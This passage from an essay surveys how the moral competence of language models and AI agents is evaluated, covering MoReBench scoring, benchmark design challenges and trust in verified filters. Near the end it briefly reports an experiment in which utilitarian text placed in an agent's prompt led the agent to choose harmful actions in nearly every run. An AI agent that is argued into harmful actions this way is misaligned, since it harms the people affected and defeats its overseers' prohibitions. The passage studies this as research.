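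The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism. UAB Reporter describes this as variation in moral standards between cultures and areas of life, which no clever test can resolve, so Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may be needed to develop evaluations for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes the problem as models' ability to answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints rather than a stable one. The two descriptions can lead to opposite verdicts. A model that gives different advice about a funeral in Lagos and in Oslo may be respecting local customs or may have no settled view. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which differences between the two places should affect the advice.

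*Position* (2026) argues that evaluations should test whether a model can work out what its values require in practice, as well as what it values. A model might rank privacy above convenience but fail to identify what a clinic's receptionist may say over the telephone.

Low scores can be as misleading as high ones. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the experts' criteria in MoReBench and judged 44% of them too specific by the benchmark's own instructions. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3, so much of the models' apparent weakness came from the marking. But the new marking barely separates the models. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar leave open whether any of the models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

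### Four challenges for a shared benchmark

Dennis and colleagues want the field to build a common set of test problems, and they describe four difficulties in doing so. One is deciding what the benchmark should evaluate. A chatbot makes a moral judgement when it says revenge pornography is wrong, and a moral choice when it then refuses to create some. Comparing several options is a further ability, and a single score for "ethical competence" doesn't show which of these abilities the tester measured.

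It also matters whether a person or the machine will act on the output. In a well-known example, Hal has lost his insulin and could save his life by breaking into Carla's house to take hers. If a machine only advises Hal, he is the one who would break in, and what is right for a person may not be right for a robot. A good score for advice is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave when acting on its own.

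Systems also differ in what they treat as moral. GenEth, a program for analysing ethical dilemmas, treats a robot's readiness for work as a moral consideration, so recharging the battery becomes an ethical decision. Arkin's governor forbids attacks on cultural landmarks without deriving the ban from any deeper value. Dennis and colleagues think machines should give reasons for their choices, partly because an observer can then disagree with a choice and still accept that the machine made it competently. The reasons support that judgement only if they are the ones that produced the choice.

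The last difficulty is that many moral problems have no single correct answer. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 52 of the 69 papers compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should specify a range of acceptable outcomes and perhaps also assess the reasons. For the relief trip, a tester unsure how much a promise should count could accept both KEEP and SWITCH and reject only CROSS. A vehicle that chose randomly between KEEP and SWITCH would then get full marks, so the tester would also need to check that it treats similar cases the same way.

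### When good behaviour is enough

Some critics would say that most of this effort is unnecessary, because the people who live in the closed zone care whether the vehicle stays out, not why. Dennis and colleagues observe that many people considering a machine for everyday use want basic competence rather than an ability to solve dilemmas. They want to know whether a car will drive safely, or whether a medical system will put patients before its designers' sponsorship deals.

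*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) argues that older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed a transparent design, which language models don't have. It proposes ten functional criteria instead, including agreement with moral standards and sensitivity to context. We already treat people in much the same way. A company hires an accountant with a good record and has an auditor check the books, rather than examining the accountant's motives.

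Ethical reasoning can make an agent less dependable, because an agent that can consider whether a rule applies can also conclude that it doesn't. When Wang and colleagues put utilitarian text in an agent's prompt and let harmful actions succeed, the agent chose the harmful course in nearly every run. A simple filter applies its rule whatever arguments it is given, and an auditor can read its rule and its log. For a narrow job with clear prohibitions, a verified filter and a long record without violations are better grounds for trust than a high score in moral reasoning that nobody can inspect.

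Haas and colleagues reply that moral competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. An agent that responds to the right considerations has some chance of handling new situations, which a clean record doesn't cover. The disagreement depends on how tightly designers can confine an agent. Snoswell and colleagues say that autonomous agents must be able to reason ethically on the spot unless designers can confine them tightly enough to anticipate every ethical consideration and settle every conflict in advance.

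The relief vehicle might meet that condition, with one rule, one promise and a map, but a household assistant could not. For many jobs between these two, the designer could list the ordinary cases and have the agent refer everything else to a person. The agent wouldn't have to resolve dilemmas, but it would have to notice when a case isn't ordinary. This ability to notice declined in several of the models Kilov and colleagues tested when the relevant details were no longer highlighted in the scenarios.
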